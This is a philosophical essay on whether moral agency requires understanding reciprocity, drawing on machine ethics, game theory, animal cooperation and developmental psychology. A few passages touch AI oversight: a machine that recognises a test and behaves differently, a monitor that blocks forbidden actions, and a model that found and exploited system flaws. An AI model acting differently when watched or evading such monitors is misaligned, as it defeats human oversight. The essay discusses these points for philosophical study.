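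### Acting for moral reasons without feeling anything

Semler reaches the same possibility by a different argument. She keeps the demanding capacities that most philosophers require of a moral agent. She argues that none of them requires phenomenal consciousness, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being. She does require access consciousness, which means only that information is available for reasoning, memory and the like.

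Semler begins with intentional action, which is usually understood as behaviour caused in the right way by beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country will pack her passport for a trip to Zurich, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel any longing for it. Semler argues that if these states can guide action without any feeling, a being that never felt anything could act.

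Moral concepts are harder because some of them seem to be about feelings. A being that had never been in pain would not know what pain is like, but it could know that people try to avoid it, that it affects their behaviour and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations. Raffaele Rodogno has argued that nobody can fully grasp "wrong" without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks them to a blind woman who uses a device to detect the frequency of light. She could draw most of the usual inferences about colours but would not grasp why some colours calm people. Semler answers that the blind woman still has the concept of red, and that she can learn that blue is calming and even study why.

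A moral agent must also respond to moral reasons. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower way that would hurt nobody. He has to notice the danger to the bystander, count it as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his plans because of it. Sympathy often helps people do this, but Semler thinks what matters is whether the information reaches the agent and affects the decision.

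Semler's last capacity is moral understanding, which she explains with a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give the explanation in her own words, and reach the right conclusion in similar but not identical cases. This helps a defender of premise 1, because an agent could hardly have this understanding without grasping reciprocity. Suppose a machine can explain that Ben wronged Ana by leaving her parcel in the rain, because she was relying on him. If it can't reach the same conclusion when Ana is relying on the machine, it has failed to apply the explanation to a similar case.

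Carissa Véliz objects that a competent moral agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain, though it need not have felt every kind of pain. Semler replies that familiarity with one feeling often does little to help someone understand another. Having been sad, for example, does not equip someone to understand depression. We also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

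These examples show that people can do without a particular experience, but everyone in them has had others, so it doesn't follow that an agent could do without all experience. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness and that her claim is partly speculative. She thinks her opponents must now explain what a little experience of pain would add.

Christian List argues, as Gogoshin reports, that a company can be responsible if it can judge its choices by moral standards, get the information it needs and control what it does, perhaps with the help of an ethics committee. Semler does not rest her case on companies as real examples of moral agents without an inner life, because the people on such a committee are conscious.

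Semler relies more on the philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does but feels nothing. Suppose it injures someone, knows that this was wrong, explains why and offers compensation. Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. Himma would ask what use it is to blame something that cannot feel ashamed. Semler answers that some ways of praising and blaming might be pointless, such as praise meant to make the recipient happy, but that an act can deserve praise even if nobody has a reason to express it.

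The zombie needs a motive as well as knowledge. Semler thinks it could want other people to be well off, and might even have fewer selfish wants than we do, since getting its own way would bring it no pleasure. Her opponents dispute whether wanting others to be well off in this way counts as caring about them.

### Rawls's citizens without sentience

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue for a similar conclusion using the work of John Rawls, who makes reciprocity central to justice. They draw on his later book *Political Liberalism*, in which citizens count as free and equal persons if they have two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of their own good. Rawls had already named both capacities in section 77 of his earlier book.

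Both powers contribute to reciprocity. A being without a sense of justice could want things, but would not recognise that other people's claims are valid regardless of what it wants. A being without a conception of the good would have no ends of its own for others to help or hinder, so nobody would have to justify their conduct to it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that the sense of justice enables a being to offer justifications, and the conception of the good makes it an appropriate recipient of them. Anything with both powers would seem to satisfy premise 1. They argue that it would not have to be sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad.

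A citizen can know the principles of justice and work out whether a new tax would break them without any special feeling. Acting from the principles is harder to ascribe to a machine, because Rawls contrasts it with merely acting in accordance with them. A person who merely acts in accordance with them keeps to fair terms while it suits him and will stop when the balance of power changes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say this person's commitment is flawed because it is fragile, not because it lacks warmth. A machine would therefore act from the principles if it kept to them reliably when circumstances changed, including when it would gain by breaking them.

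They add that nobody can observe a human citizen's motives either, and that a machine is easier to test. Researchers could put it through the same vote many times, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether it sticks to the same principles. They concede that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently.

Reliability still doesn't seem to be enough. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that one way to make a machine's commitment robust is to add a component that monitors the machine and blocks any forbidden action it proposes. But a man whose sister follows him round the shops and puts back everything he pockets isn't honest, even though he never leaves with stolen goods. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could answer that the component is part of the machine, as a conscience is part of a person. That would be more convincing if the reasons for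 the block also led the rest of the machine to stop proposing forbidden actions. They also suggest looking inside the machine to see whether the principles contribute to its decisions, which is a better test than reliability alone.

The conception of the good raises a different difficulty. People can value things other than feelings, as when an artist cares about her work and not her own happiness, but it is unclear that a being has a good of its own if nothing can go well or badly for it. A spreadsheet, for example, is no better off when it shows a profit. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that only some theories of welfare make it depend on feeling. On others, a being does well if it achieves its aims or has goods such as knowledge. Rawls wanted an account of citizens that people with very different philosophies could share, so he could not build in one contested theory of welfare.

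This is a good answer on behalf of Rawls. But someone who doesn't need to stay neutral can still doubt that a machine loses anything when it fails to achieve its aims, as in the case of the delivery robot banned from the pavements.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think any existing AI system has the two powers. Their candidates are language-model agents, in which a language model plans, remembers and uses tools to pursue tasks. They doubt that a language model alone will ever qualify, because people exercise the two powers over a whole life, while a running copy of a model may last only minutes. They think the memory and tools that current agents add are not enough either. In their view, the powers will not appear by themselves as models improve, but engineers may soon be able to design a system that has them.

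### Starting from what people do when they hold one another responsible

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should ask how far to include machines in practices that normally involve moral agents, such as assigning responsibility, instead of debating which conditions a machine must meet to be a moral agent. One of their reasons is that the existing debate makes little difference to what anyone should do. Floridi and Sanders drop inner states from the definition of a moral agent because people cannot observe one another's experiences directly. Johansson keeps inner states in the definition but says we should treat anyone who shows the usual signs of them as if they had them. The two sides could therefore treat the same robot in the same way, despite disagreeing about what a moral agent is.

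The proposal suits a hospital deciding whether to let a program discharge patients. The managers must decide who will check its decisions, who will hear complaints and what will change after a mistake. But they can't decide what will change without knowing what the program can do with a complaint. If it can't process complaints, patients will need a person to complain to. The managers therefore still have to ask about the program's capacities, but their questions are narrower and more useful.

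Gogoshin also starts from practice, but draws a conclusion about what a responsible agent is. The argument takes from Strawson the idea that responsible agents are those who can meet a society's basic demands, and then looks at what people's praise and blame respond to:

1. People see what others do, but not their reasons for doing it. They seldom ask why someone behaved well, so a man who carries his neighbour's shopping to impress onlookers gets the same thanks as one who wants to help.
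2. Blame works mainly through its sting. It makes people avoid behaviour that others disapprove of, whether or not they see what is wrong with it.
3. Praise and blame therefore pick out and encourage the capacity to behave reliably as moral norms require.
4. A robot could have that capacity, and if it did, it would be morally responsible.

To support the second step, Gogoshin imagines a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment gives him an unpleasant feeling to avoid next time and new obligations, such as to apologise, but it does not teach him that he ought to keep his promise, because he already knew that. Gogoshin thinks some people do go on to act for moral reasons, but that something other than praise and blame leads them to do so. Gogoshin leaves to others the question of whether engineers can get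 a robot to follow moral norms.

If this is right, premise 1 is too strong. A robot that always returned favours because its makers had trained it to could be a responsible agent without understanding why it should return them. The argument is persuasive about how people raise small children and how much adult good behaviour comes from habit and the wish for approval. But people who act from habit may still have the understanding that premise 1 requires.

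Gogoshin's third step also leaves out the excuses that Strawson described. If the man was late because his daughter fell ill, his friend will stop resenting him, even though the lateness caused just as much trouble. Gogoshin accepts that people look into motives after a wrong, but thinks that what they find is unreliable and affects how they punish more than how they first react. But the friend's resentment depends on whether he thinks the man showed him contempt, not on how he would punish him.

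Another consequence, harder to accept, is that a lifelong swindler would not be a responsible agent, while a robot that never broke a moral norm would be. This follows from Gogoshin's claim that adults who constantly break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them, even though people treat them as responsible. Yet the swindler is exactly the sort of person whom people hold responsible, and the argument was supposed to start from how people assign responsibility.

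It is also unclear what anyone could do when the robot goes wrong. It would not be hurt by blame, and it could not feel guilty or seek forgiveness in any sense that would satisfy its victim. Gogoshin uses a distinction from the philosopher Angela Smith, who holds that someone can be to blame even when actively blaming them would be inappropriate. Other arrangements may then make up for what the robot lacks, but they would have to involve people who can answer for the robot.

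### Who answers for the machine

Joanna Bryson thinks that people should remain responsible for machines, whatever machines become able to do. She treats ethics as the behaviour that maintains a society, and a moral agent as anything that a society holds responsible for what it does. Being able to act morally requires much less. A being needs only to have more than one option, one of which its society considers better, and to be able to recognise that option and act on it. Bryson thinks a well-trained dog can do this, and that engineers can build programs that do it too. But a small child can also know that she should have behaved better, and we still hold her parents responsible when she breaks a window.

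Bryson's main argument begins with a trick question: would it be moral to build a machine that might choose, of its own will, to do anything less than the most moral thing? Following Daniel Dennett, she thinks we credit a machine with a will of its own only when we have no better way to explain what it does. If its makers can explain its behaviour, it is their tool and they are responsible for what it does, and if they can't, they are responsible for building something too obscure to check. Surprising behaviour doesn't excuse them, because they had a duty to test the machine and watch for surprises.

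Bryson also thinks that making machines responsible would be bad for people. A company could set up a machine to carry its debts and legal liabilities, and when the machine went bankrupt or a court locked it up, nobody would be deterred. Punishment would mean something to the machine only if it could suffer, and she thinks it would be wrong to build one that can suffer when we could avoid it. The comparison with children is also limited, because children grow into the adults who make up a society, whereas companies sell machines as finished products. She allows that treating a very opaque machine as a moral agent might one day be the simplest way to control it, but says nobody has shown this to be necessary.

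On her view, the owner or operator is responsible for what a machine does, and the manufacturer is responsible if it malfunctions. Sullins takes a similar view of machines that don't meet his conditions. If a person steers the robot from a distance, its designers, programmers and users take the praise or blame. He compares a robot that makes some decisions for itself to a guard dog, and places most of the responsibility on those who chose to own and use it.

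In the clinic example, patients could therefore complain to the clinic, which never looked in the junk folder, and to the supplier, if it knew that its program had trouble with misspelt messages. If both took every reasonable precaution, there may be nobody to blame. Semler thinks some of these gaps in responsibility are real. The law could still make the clinic or the supplier pay compensation, because people can owe it for accidents that were not their fault. Semler also argues that it is wrong to hand moral decisions to present AI systems, however reliable they are, because what should have been someone's moral action then becomes mere behaviour.

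One reply to Bryson is that makers no longer control their machines closely enough to answer for everything they do. Sullins compares programmers to parents, who influence what their children do but are not its only cause. The comparison fits recent systems even better. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which found serious flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them. In almost every case, people only told it to look for a flaw, and nobody chose the steps it took. But Anthropic decided not to release the model to the general public because of what it could do. Bryson can say that people should answer for decisions like this, even when they could not have predicted the details.

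A more serious problem is that a society can't make something responsible just by deciding that it is. A village might blame the river for drowning a child and forbid it to rise again, but the river could not answer the charge or obey the order. Bryson's own account of moral action includes the ability to recognise what a society approves of, so she presumably agrees that a being's capacities limit a society's choice about whether to hold it responsible. Premise 1 could be one of those limits, ruling out beings that a society cannot sensibly hold responsible and leaving the society to decide about the rest.

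It is less clear that a society may refuse to recognise a being that has every relevant capacity. Parents can decide whether to have a child, but once she has grown up they can't decide that she is not a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that, similarly, a machine with both of Rawls's moral powers would be a source of valid claims even if people found that inconvenient. They do not infer that people should treat it exactly like a human citizen, because its needs for continued existence and its reasons for cooperating might be very different from ours. They think that what people and such machines owed one another would have to be worked out afresh.

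They agree with Bryson that governments and AI companies should decide deliberately whether to create such machines. She advises against creating them, which would avoid the problem if everyone followed her advice. But if one company built such a machine anyway, it might ask why it had to follow rules that gave it no standing to complain. The answer that society had decided so would give it no reason to accept those rules.

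## Whether reciprocal behaviour requires understanding

Gogoshin's robot, which returns favours only because its makers trained it to, has counterparts in nature. A wasp that enters a young fig can pollinate the flowers inside or lay her eggs in them. If she lays eggs in almost all of them and pollinates too few, the tree often drops the fig, and her offspring die. The tree returns harm for harm without a brain. Biologists have also described reciprocal behaviour, or something close to it, in fish, birds, bats and monkeys, and their explanations seldom require the animals to understand what they owe one another.

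### How returning favours can evolve

Helping others is a puzzle for evolutionary theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of a monkey that sees a predator and keeps quiet. It avoids drawing attention to itself and still benefits when other monkeys call, so natural selection should favour the silent ones. Part of the answer is that animals often help relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Trivers's (1971) *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* explained how help could also evolve between unrelated animals.

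One of his examples is a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody helps him. A rescuer would run a one-in-twenty risk that both of them drown. If the two never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing from the risk he took. But if the man he saves would do the same for him in a later accident, each of them swaps a one-in-two risk of death for two risks of one in twenty, or about one in ten.

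*Why be nice?* (Stevens and Hauser, 2004) summarises the conditions that must hold for the exchange to benefit those who take part: the help must burden the giver little and benefit the receiver a lot, the same individuals must have repeated chances to help each other, and they must be able to detect cheats. If they couldn't detect cheats, a man who accepted rescue but never rescued anyone would do better than everyone else, and his descendants would take over.

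Trivers applied the theory to small fish that eat parasites off larger ones, to birds' warning calls, and to people. He suggested that gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved because they keep such exchanges going. If he is right, the reactive attitudes Strawson described may have evolved partly because trading favours is advantageous, though people who feel them are not usually thinking about the advantages.

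Carter (2014), in *The reciprocity controversy*, explains that psychologists who compare species often define altruism by an animal's goals or motives, while evolutionary biologists define it by its effects on survival and reproduction. In the biologists' sense, a fish can be a reciprocal altruist without being kind or having any idea of a bargain.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game that makes the problem exact. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

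If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating, and if the partner defects, the player gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is therefore better whatever the partner does, so two players who meet once and care only about points will both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. They will also defect throughout if they know how many rounds they will play. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first.

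The result can change if the players never know which round is the last. Let *w* be the probability that another round follows any given round. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If everyone in a population plays tit-for-tat, a newcomer with a different strategy can spread only if it scores more against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat scores against itself.

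Of the endless possible strategies, only two need checking: constant defection, and alternating between defection and cooperation. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the newcomer's last one, so the newcomer is always in one of two situations, with tit-for-tat about to either cooperate or defect. The best plan makes the same move each time a situation recurs. If the newcomer cooperates when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, it will cooperate forever and score exactly what tit-for-tat scores. If it defects, tit-for-tat will defect next. The newcomer can then defect again, which leads to constant defection, or cooperate, which makes tit-for-tat cooperate again and leads to alternation.

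Two tit-for-tat players get 3 points in every round. Since the second round happens with probability *w*, the third with probability *w*², and so on, each expects

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)

A constant defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which comes to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Tit-for-tat does at least as well if

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least one half.

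A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, then 0, then 5, and so on. That adds up to 5/(1 − *w*²), and tit-for-tat does at least as well if

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5/(1 − *w*²)

Since 1 − *w*² = (1 − *w*)(1 + *w*), this simplifies to 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, so *w* must be at least two thirds. This is the stricter condition, so a tit-for-tat population that meets it can resist both rivals.

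| Chance of another round (*w*) | Average number of rounds | Tit-for-tat scores | Constant defector scores | Alternator scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 13.9 |

With these payoffs, three rounds on average are enough. But the calculation shows only that tit-for-tat can last once everyone plays it. A population of constant defectors is also stable, because a lone tit-for-tat player loses the first round to each of them and never makes up the loss. Tit-for-tat can spread if its players meet one another often enough. They do better than the defectors around them when 3*p* + (1 − *p*)*w* > 1, where *p* is the share of their games played with each other. When *w* is two thirds, that share must be more than one in seven. Relatives who live close together might easily meet that condition.

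### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. The fourteen entries and a program that chose at random played one another in games of 200 rounds. Some entries were elaborate, including one that built a statistical model of its opponent and calculated the best reply. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, was the simplest entry and had the highest average score.

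Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62 from six countries, and Rapoport's tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod concluded from some three million moves that it did well because it never defected first, retaliated when the other player defected, and went back to cooperating after a single retaliation. He also simulated a long series of further tournaments in which successful programs became more common and unsuccessful ones died out, until only tit-for-tat was left.

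Tit-for-tat won even though it can't outscore any individual opponent, since it never defects more often than the other player. Against a constant defector over 200 rounds, it would lose by 199 points to 204. Its advantage is that two tit-for-tat players get 600 points each, while two constant defectors get 200 each. Its success therefore depends on having enough partners that respond to cooperation, and a different field of entries might have produced a different winner.

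Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident stops them. Stevens and Hauser describe a rival strategy called win–stay, lose–shift, which repeats its last move after a good result (5 or 3 points) and changes it after a bad one (1 or 0). After an accidental defection, two players who use it both defect once and then both return to cooperation. In simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund that included chance errors, this strategy could emerge and remain stable. A player using it needs to track only its own last move and the result, not what the other player did.

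A programmer can write either strategy in a few lines. Tit-for-tat only needs to store the other player's last move and copy it. The program doesn't represent the other player as someone with a complaint, or register that it has given cause for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Biological Altruism* points out that reciprocal altruism may evolve even without individual recognition if each creature deals with only one or a few others in its lifetime.

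### Blood sharing among vampire bats

Vampire bats are a more interesting case because they live in groups and return help only after a delay. *A Proximate Perspective on Reciprocal Altruism* (Brosnan and de Waal, 2002) describes the biologist Gerald Wilkinson's 1984 study of female bats that roost together for life. A bat cannot survive more than three days without blood, and adults miss a meal about once every ten days. A bat that has fed will sometimes bring up blood for one that has not.

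Wilkinson's evidence for reciprocity was weaker than the resemblance between blood sharing and insurance suggests. Most of the sharing was between mothers and their offspring, and the rest was among close relatives or bats that often roosted together. As Brosnan and de Waal point out, he had no evidence that a bat gave blood because the recipient had fed her before.

Gerald Carter and Wilkinson later studied the question in captivity by fasting 20 bats, one at a time, over two years. In *Food Sharing in Vampire Bats* (2013), they reported that the amount of food a bat had received from a partner was a much better predictor of how much she gave that partner than their relatedness was. Most pairs that shared food were unrelated. In 2020, Carter and other colleagues reported that bats who started as strangers groomed each other first, and that some began sharing food as the grooming increased.

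These studies make it much harder to explain the food sharing only as help for relatives, but they do not show that bats keep track of what they give and receive. A bat might become attached to a companion who grooms and feeds her, and feed that companion because of the attachment. What the two gave each other would roughly balance over the years even if neither remembered any of it.

### Three ways to produce a fair exchange

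Brosnan and de Waal distinguish three mechanisms that can make animals return benefits, each of which needs a different kind of mind.

| Mechanism | Why the exchange balances | What the animal must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry-based | Each partner helps those it is close to, and closeness is mutual | Treat familiar companions or relatives differently from others |
| Attitudinal | Each partner responds to how friendly the other is being | Notice another's attitude and respond to it soon afterwards |
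| Calculated | Each partner keeps a mental record of favours | Remember who did what, and adjust later help to match |

The first mechanism is easy to mistake for the third. De Waal (2000) points out that animals that help whoever they spend time with will give and receive about equally, because A spends as much time with B as B spends with A. He and Brosnan think this is the most likely explanation for most reported cases, including impala, which take turns removing ticks from each other's heads and necks, and vampire bats.

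Force can produce a balanced result. Brosnan and de Waal describe an experiment with keas, a kind of parrot, in which one bird had to stand on a lever for another to get food. In pairs, the dominant bird forced the other to stand there and ate everything. In a larger group, the birds' ranking was not linear, so every bird could bully some other bird and got something to eat. Someone who looked only at how much each bird ate might think they were taking turns.

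To rule out friendship as the explanation for reciprocal sharing, de Waal compared the same pairs of capuchin monkeys on different days. He put two females on either side of a mesh and gave one of them apple for twenty minutes. He then took the apple away and gave the other carrots. He did this six times with each of sixteen pairs. When the first monkey let her partner take more than usual, the partner tended to do the same in return. Friendship could not explain this variation, since the pairs stayed the same. De Waal thinks each monkey was responding to the other's mood. A generous monkey comes close to the mesh and is relaxed about losing food, and her partner becomes friendlier too, without keeping track of how much food she received.

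Chimpanzees seem to keep something more like a record of past favours. De Waal's team spent an hour and a half observing which chimpanzees groomed each other, then gave the group bundles of leafy branches within half an hour. Adults were more likely to share with a chimpanzee that had groomed them earlier. Being groomed did not make them more generous to everyone, so a good mood cannot fully explain this. Grooming also had a larger effect on sharing between chimpanzees that seldom groomed each other. They may have been rewarding an unusual effort, but Brosnan and de Waal note that unexpected grooming may just be easier to notice, or that close friends may keep less careful track.

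If close friends do keep less careful track, calculated reciprocity is not obviously a step closer to morality. Suppose Ben helps Ana move a wardrobe because she has been kind to him lately, while his landlord notes every favour in a book and collects on each. The landlord uses the more demanding mechanism, but Ben is more likely to see that Ana could ask him for help if she needed it. The landlord can record what others owe him without recognising that his tenants have the same right to a mended boiler as he has to the rent.

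Birds can respond to past help too. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Indrikis Krams and colleagues with 32 pairs of flycatchers, small birds that gather to drive off owls. Each pair had one set of neighbours that had helped them against an owl and another that had not. When both sets of neighbours then had an owl near their nests, 30 pairs went to the neighbours that had helped them and the other two stayed at home.

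The flycatchers helped only neighbours that had helped them, but a person who understood reciprocity would want to know why the others had stayed away. If someone had shut those neighbours in their nest box, their absence would show no lack of goodwill, which is Strawson's point about excuses. The rule "help those who helped you" makes no exception for such cases. An experimenter could test whether the birds make one by letting them see why their neighbours had not come. An animal that took the reason into account would be doing more than returning like for like.

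### Why keeping accounts is rare

Stevens and Hauser think reciprocity between unrelated animals is rare, perhaps absent outside humans, because it is too mentally demanding. An animal has to wait for its reward, judge whether it got back as much as it gave, and remember who owes what.

To compare how impatient pigeons, rats and people are, the only species for which they report estimates, they use a standard formula. If a reward is worth *A* now, its value after a delay *D* is

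*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*)

where a larger *k* means less patience. Experiments gave a *k* of 0.67 per second for pigeons and 0.17 per second for rats, so food loses half its value to a pigeon after about a second and a half, and to a rat after about six seconds. For people the figure was 0.014 per month, which means that half the value is gone only after about six years. The comparison is not quite fair, because the pigeons and rats were waiting for food and the people for money. Someone who has missed lunch might look more like a rat. Stevens and Hauser also mention that blue jays, which prefer immediate rewards in the laboratory, store acorns in autumn.

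An experiment with blue jays supports the idea that impatience hinders reciprocity. David Stephens and colleagues had pairs of jays play a repeated prisoner's dilemma by choosing between perches, with food as the payoff. One bird in each pair chose freely, while the experimenters made its partner either play tit-for-tat or always defect. The free bird cooperated consistently only when its partner played tit-for-tat and the food built up in a clear tube over several rounds before the bird could eat it. When food came after every round, cooperation collapsed, even with a tit-for-tat partner.

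Reciprocity is also limited by how well an animal can count. A rat that has to press a key four times for food usually gets it right, but if it has to press 24 times, it may stop anywhere between 20 and 30. Rhesus monkeys reliably choose the larger of two amounts of food only when both are small or the difference is large. An animal with these abilities could trade one banana for one banana, but would not notice if it gave 25 nuts and got back 22.

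Memory limits affect how reciprocity works even in people. Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind had volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and made some of them play the card-matching game Memory between rounds. The uninterrupted players used strategies similar to win–stay, lose–shift, while the interrupted players used a forgiving form of tit-for-tat. The two groups got similar results overall, which suggests that people can cooperate quite well using a strategy that requires less memory.

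Stevens and Hauser's argument therefore applies mainly to calculated reciprocity. Symmetry-based reciprocity doesn't require keeping track of favours, and tit-for-tat with a single partner requires remembering only that partner's last move. These simpler mechanisms may be good enough for animals, which would also explain why it is hard to find animals that keep careful track of favours.

The argument that reciprocity needs a certain level of cognition doesn't support premise 2, because it concerns the abilities an animal needs to carry out a complicated exchange, not an understanding of reciprocity. Those abilities are patience, counting and memory, and a cheap computer has all three. A spreadsheet can record ten thousand debts to the penny and keep the records for thirty years until the debts are repaid. If these abilities amounted to an understanding of reciprocity, an accounting program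 would understand it better than any human does.

### What the first premise has to mean

Like the parcel locker, Axelrod's winning program, tit-for-tat, would satisfy premise 1 if reciprocal behaviour were enough. Someone who also thought that reciprocity was the whole of moral agency would have to call the program a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders might accept some programs as agents in their weaker sense, but nobody could sensibly ask this one to justify its last defection, so the premise must be about understanding.

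Trivers's theory and Axelrod's tournaments explain why reciprocal behaviour is common and stable, but they don't explain why morality requires reciprocity, although people sometimes cite them as if they did. Reciprocal behaviour can spread whether or not anyone understands it. Gauthier's account of constrained maximisers has the same problem, since an inborn habit of honest dealing would benefit them just as much. Premise 1 therefore needs other support, and Darwall's argument that a demand presupposes someone who can accept it as legitimate is a more promising source.

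Cooperation between machines is also limited evidence of understanding. A program that cooperates in a repeated game, whether it is three lines of code or a large language model, may be copying its partner's last move. We cannot tell from its score whether it understands that its partner could object to being cheated, as it could itself.

### Whether understanding is only more complicated behaviour

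A critic can reply that this contrast between behaviour and understanding is too sharp. We find out that Ben understands reciprocity from what he says and does. He admits that Ana can use his hallway because he used hers, accepts her excuse when she forgets a parcel, and objects when a neighbour wants favours from everybody and does none. Without all of this, it is unclear what "understanding" would refer to. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued along these lines in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he held that understanding something is largely being able and disposed to do certain things, not having a hidden process behind them.

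On this view, tit-for-tat lacks understanding because it does too little. A programmer could add rules for forgiving accidental defections, making amends for the program's own accidents, and refusing to exploit partners who cannot retaliate. With enough such rules, the program might do everything Ben does in these situations. The critic would say that it then understood reciprocity as well as he does, and would challenge anyone who disagreed to say what was missing.

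Ned Block answered this kind of view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies to each remark by looking up what comes next. It could talk like an intelligent person for that long, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance. A similar machine could store the right response to every request, excuse and complaint that Ana might make in an afternoon. It would behave like Ben, but it would never work out that she may ask of it what it asks of her.

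Block's example is a persuasive objection to defining understanding by behaviour alone, but a weaker reason to distrust behaviour as evidence of understanding. Nobody could build his machine, because there are too many possible conversations, and a real machine that copes with cases its makers did not foresee must have some more general method of finding answers. That method could still be the wrong one, such as guessing well what will please the listener, so it helps to examine the machine's inner workings as well as its behaviour.

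Premise 1 can be defended on either view. If Ryle is right, it requires a wide range of abilities, including the ability to recognise a complaint against oneself in a case one has not met before. If Block is right, it also requires that these abilities come from the right kind of process. Tit-for-tat meets neither requirement. Neither requirement excludes machines in general. On Ryle's view, the programmer who kept adding rules might eventually produce a program that understands, although there may be no particular rule that marks the point where understanding began.

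The most useful tests would hold a being to a rule that it has used in its own favour. Suppose a robot carer that has complained about a blocked corridor leaves its own trolley there, and a porter complains. A robot with the instruction "move it when asked" would move the trolley, but it would also do so for a prankster, and the next night it would block the corridor again until somebody asked. A robot that understood the porter's complaint would recognise it as the same complaint it had made, and would find somewhere else to leave the trolley.

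## When children and animals come to understand reciprocity

Young children, like the robot carer with its trolley, often fail to apply their complaints about others to themselves. A three-year-old who howls when her brother takes her spade may take his a minute later and see no connection. By ten she will usually see it, though she may still take his spade. If premise 2 is right, she has reached a level of cognition she lacked at three, and psychologists should be able to say roughly when.

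### Piaget's marble players

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied when children come to understand reciprocity in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), partly through the game of marbles. He asked boys to teach him the game, and then asked them where its rules came from and whether anyone could change them. Marbles suited his purpose because older boys taught the rules to younger ones, with little involvement from adults.

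When two boys of about five played side by side, each played in his own way, and both might say they had won. Yet boys of this age thought the rules were sacred. Some said that their fathers or God had made them, and that a new rule would be wrong even if everybody wanted it. Boys of about ten and older followed the rules much more closely, but thought the players could change them by agreement.

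Piaget explained the change as a shift in the kind of respect children have for others. A small child respects adults without expecting the same respect in return, and takes a rule to be whatever they command. Children who play together as equals have to settle their quarrels without anyone in charge, so they come to respect one another and to see rules as terms they all accept. Piaget thought this required experience of cooperating with equals as well as growing intelligence. If he was right, a very clever child who had only taken orders might not understand reciprocity.

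He also told children pairs of stories. In one pair, John opens a door without knowing there is a tray of cups behind it and breaks fifteen of them, while Henry breaks one cup as he climbs up to steal some jam. Younger children tended to think John was naughtier because he did more damage, and older children tended to blame Henry because he was trying to steal.

When Piaget asked children whether it was right to hit back, the youngest often said no, because adults forbid it. Older children said it was fair to return exactly as many blows as they had received, and some of the oldest preferred to forgive, since revenge would never end. Piaget thought that children first practise reciprocity as an exchange and later ask what they would want in the other person's place, which is the understanding that premise 1 requires.

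The story of the cups probably makes young children look less capable than they are, because the well-meaning boy also does far more damage. In *Factors Influencing Young Children's Use of Motives and Outcomes as Moral Criteria* (1980), Sharon Nelson varied motive and outcome separately. When she told three-year-olds about a boy who threw a ball to a friend, either to play with him or to hurt him, and made the motive obvious, they took it into account. Most young children also distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, which shows that they don't treat every rule as an adult's command.

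Piaget found both kinds of respect in the same child, and thought adults could fall back into the earlier kind. He did not think that children passed through sharply separate stages.

### Kohlberg's stages

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, extended Piaget's work to adolescents and proposed a stricter sequence. For his 1958 doctoral thesis, he interviewed 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16 about moral dilemmas. In the most famous, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife, and the chemist who discovered it refuses to lower the price. Kohlberg cared less about whether a boy thought Heinz should steal the drug than about the boy's reasons. He eventually described six stages of moral reasoning.

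| Stage | What makes an act right | How a person at this stage thinks about give and take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying and avoiding punishment | The strong give orders and others comply |
| 2 | Serving one's own interests and making fair deals | "I'll help you if you help me" |
| 3 | Being a good son, friend or neighbour | "How would I feel in her place?" |
| 4 | Keeping the law and maintaining society | Everyone owes the community the same duties |
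| 5 | Respecting rights and terms that people could freely agree to | Laws must be fair to those who live under them |
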